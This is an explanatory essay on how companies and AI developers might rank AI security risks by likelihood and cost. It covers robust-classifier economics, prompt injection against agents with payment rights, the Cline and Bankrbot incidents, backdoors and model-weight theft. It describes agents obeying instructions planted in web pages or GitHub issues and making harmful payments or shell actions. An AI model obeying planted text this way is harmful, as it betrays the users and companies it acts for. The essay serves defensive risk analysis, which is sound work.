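Apruzzese and colleagues want every threat model to include costs for both sides. The defender first estimates roughly how likely an attack is by comparing what the attacker would gain with what the attack would cost them, then simulates the attack to see how much damage it does. Likelihood and damage together give the risk, and a countermeasure is worth building only if it costs much less than the damage it prevents. Under this method, an attack with severe effects can rank low because nobody has a good reason to carry it out.

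In the evidence on phishing, spam and stolen passwords, criminals mostly chose the cheapest method that worked. Konstantin Berlin of Sophos asked why his company should prioritise adversarial examples when plenty of more common attacks were already getting past its products.

Ordinary software provides a base rate for how often attackers exploit known flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 software flaws published in 2026 by November 13, and 1,363 that attackers had exploited, or about 1.4%. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers had exploited one of them, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). A company that fixed flaws in the order they appeared would spend nearly all its time on ones that attackers ignore.

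The 1.4% compares the exploited flaws that VulnCheck recorded in a period with all the flaws published in the same period (Garrity, 2026, VulnCheck, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). It is not the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw. Attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after publication, so some of this year's flaws will be exploited later. The ratio was 2.7% in late 2023 and fell because publication grew faster than exploitation. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, does not calculate this ratio, partly because more organisations can now register flaws.

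Nobody has a similar figure for attacks on AI models. The software figure is a good reason to rank weaknesses before fixing them, but we can't assume that criminals will use 1.4% of published prompt injections.

VulnCheck's data also show attackers targeting the ordinary software around models. It lists 28 exploited flaws in AI products. Intruders broke into its decoy servers through LangFlow, a tool for building agents. They then collected passwords and access keys, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, and installed cryptocurrency miners.

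The main objection to starting with current attacks is that attacks can become easier. Google's threat researchers counted 141 flaws that attackers exploited between January and August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. They think attackers may be using AI to study published fixes and find ways to attack unpatched machines, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026). VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. For 23% of the newly exploited flaws, the first evidence of an attack dated from the day of publication or earlier, so a defender who waited for a recorded attack would have acted too late.

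### What a robust model costs

Raff and colleagues worked out when a company should replace an ordinary classifier with a robust one, which has been hardened against adversarial examples. They assumed that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that a successful attack costs the company as much as any other error. Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks:

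```
100,000 inputs, including 1,000 attacks

Ordinary model:  5% of 99,000 + 1,000 attacks = 5,950 errors
Robust model:    5.95% of 100,000             = 5,950 errors
```

The robust model therefore has to be at least 94.05% accurate, which means losing less than one percentage point. This calculation excludes training, which can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation.

The same formula applies to Gmail's file-type model. Training the model on attacked files lowered its accuracy from 99% to 97%. Even if the training had stopped every attack, it would have been worthwhile only if at least about 2% of all files were attacks of this kind, which seems very unlikely.

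Raff's group prefers controls that work whatever the model does. A company can require a payment card before anyone queries the model, or retrain the model often enough that an attack built against the old version stops working. It can also attach a digital signature to each training example and its label, which would reveal any later change.

They also recommend checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand to get an upper bound on the rate of successful attacks. If 300 random decisions include no successful attack, the rate is probably below 1%, since at 1% there would be only a 5% chance of finding none. A company can use that bound in the formula instead of guessing.

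The result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a fraudulent loan can cost far more than an honest mistake, because the thief moves the money out of reach. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model in the example needs about 86% accuracy to break even, instead of 94%.

They also make exceptions for governments, for targets such as banks where a successful attack pays well, and for companies whose models other businesses build on. Frontier developers are in the last group, and many of their customers are governments or high-value targets. The formula describes a classifier that one company trains for itself, but when a developer trains a language model to ignore planted instructions, every customer benefits, so the cost per user is much lower. The argument against robust models, though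 strong for a shop's fraud filter, is therefore weak for the developer of a widely used model.

### Assume that the model will be fooled

*OWASP's 2026 LLM Top 10*, by the security company Mend, describes the advice that OWASP's project leads give at the start of their 2026 list. They advise companies to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and instead to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model.

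The advice comes from comparing language models with databases. Attackers used to type commands into web forms, and the database would run them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent fix, because instructions and data arrive as one text. OWASP therefore recommends giving a model only the tools it needs and asking a person to approve any action with serious consequences. Google doesn't expect any single defence to solve the problem either, and combines model testing with monitoring and ordinary security engineering.

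An agent's permissions can matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 pages a year that contain planted instructions, and obeys the instructions on 50 of them (0.5%). Each of those 50 cases has a 1% chance of causing a $5,000 loss if the agent can't make payments, and a 50% chance if it can.

```
Without payment rights:  50 × 1%  × $5,000 = $2,500 a year
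With payment rights:     50 × 50% × $5,000 = $125,000 a year
```

The model is the same in both cases. The next table shows what would happen if its developer made it harder to fool.

| Share of planted instructions obeyed | Yearly cost without payment rights | Yearly cost with payment rights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2,500 | $125,000 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $25,000 |
| 0.01% | $50 | $2,500 |

An agent that keeps its payment rights would have to obey one-fiftieth as many instructions to be as safe as the original agent without those rights. Removing the rights would make the agent that safe immediately, without waiting for a new model.

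The company might not have to remove the agent's payment permissions completely. If it limited each payment to $100, the 25 losses would total $2,500. It would also need a daily limit to stop a thief from repeating the payment. Human approval could pay for itself too. If the agent makes 20,000 payments a year and a person who earns $40 an hour spends 30 seconds on each, approval costs about $6,700. Catching one fraudulent payment in ten would save $12,500.

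The advantage of permissions comes partly from the numbers chosen. The formula multiplies its factors, so a fifty-fold reduction in any of them, including the number of planted pages, has the same effect. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions on about 8 pages in a million, so an agent that read a million random pages a year would meet only about eight. With payment rights, its expected loss would be $100 a year, which would hardly justify any new defence. Ten thousand planted pages is more realistic for a large company whose agents read messages that strangers choose to send.

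The 0.5% would also rise if attackers improved. If a criminal found wording that worked half the time, the yearly cost would be $12.5 million with payment rights and $250,000 without them. Limiting permissions would still prevent most of the loss, but a better model would then also be worth paying for.

Limits on permissions can also fail because people approve requests without reading them, or because a company doesn't know everything its agent can reach, as Cline discovered with its shared cache. These limits don't help when the attacker wants the model's answer itself, whether to train a rival model or to improve malware.

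### Ranking without exact numbers

Few companies could fill in every number in that calculation. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued a directive in June 2026 that ranks software fixes for federal agencies without requiring them to estimate probabilities. As Cornelißen summarises it, agencies answer four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the system from the internet?
- Is the flaw on the list of those that attackers have already exploited?
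- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or full control?

In the worst case, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in.

A company could ask similar questions about an agent. It can usually find out from its own settings whether strangers can put text in front of the agent and what the agent could then do. Only the second question depends on incident records, which helps because those records are incomplete. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attacks on its decoy servers that used 61 newly exploited flaws, but CISA's list included only 12 of them.

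Cline's assistant would have ranked near the top before anyone attacked it, because any GitHub user could send it text, a program could open issues automatically, and it had an unrestricted shell. A company that looked only at known attacks would have missed this risk.

### Preparing for attacks that nobody has recorded

A developer can reasonably wait for evidence when the first loss will be small and the fix is quick. After the theft through Bankrbot, for example, its operator could put the missing rule back. But a developer can't recall stolen weights. It can remove a backdoor only after finding it, and can't remove it from copies of the model that other people have already downloaded. Better protection for weights or training data may take years to build, so a developer that started after the first confirmed theft would be much too late.

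The other argument for preparing early is that attackers adapt. Google tests its assistant with the strongest automated attacks it can build because it thinks weak attacks are a poor measure of how easily the assistant can be fooled. The planted text found on ordinary websites would be a poor test, since most of the people who planted it weren't trying very hard.

The best reply is Lukošiūtė and Swanda's point that a risk assessment has to cover how often an attack will happen and how much harm it will do, as well as whether it is possible. They use research on adversarial examples as a warning. The 2013 paper that introduced these examples has more than 18,000 citations, over 7,700 of them in work on adversarial examples in image classification, yet the field has had little practical effect on security. In 2020 Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data,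 model theft or adversarial examples by 2022, but nothing in the surveys or case reports from those years suggests a share near that.

Their warning applies more to backdoors than to stolen weights. To profit from a backdoor, an attacker has to get poisoned data into training, hope the backdoor survives, and then find a use for it. Stealing weights takes an ordinary break-in, which criminals and governments carry out all the time, although the file may be much better guarded than the systems they usually get into.

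Multiplying probability by cost doesn't help much with such rare events. The first problem is that the probability is unknown. Suppose five developers had each operated for four years without a theft of their best model. If each developer had a 14% chance of a theft each year, there would be a 5% chance of no thefts at all, so the record fits any yearly chance from zero to about 14%. If a theft would cost $10 billion, each developer's expected loss would be between nothing and $1.4 billion a year. Even this range assumes that every theft becomes public, which is doubtful.

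An average also hides the difference between a nuisance and a disaster:

```
25 losses of $5,000                       = $125,000 a year
1-in-80,000 chance of losing $10 billion  = $125,000 a year
```

A company could pay for the first out of its normal budget, while the second could destroy it. Losses from agents could also hit many companies at once, because thousands of them use the same few models, and wording that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the others.

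The developer's own loss may also be the smaller part of the harm. If a criminal used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals would suffer most of the harm, and the developer's calculation wouldn't include it. Apruzzese and colleagues make the related point that in ordinary attacks, the criminal's gain often differs from the victim's loss.

A developer can still identify protections that are easy enough to justify no matter how likely weight theft is. For example, limiting the machines that store the weights to sending out one megabit a second would make copying a one-terabyte file take about 93 days, instead of 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, and give the developer much more time to notice. The limit would interfere little with machines that send out only text, but it wouldn't stop an employee from copying the file onto a storage drive.
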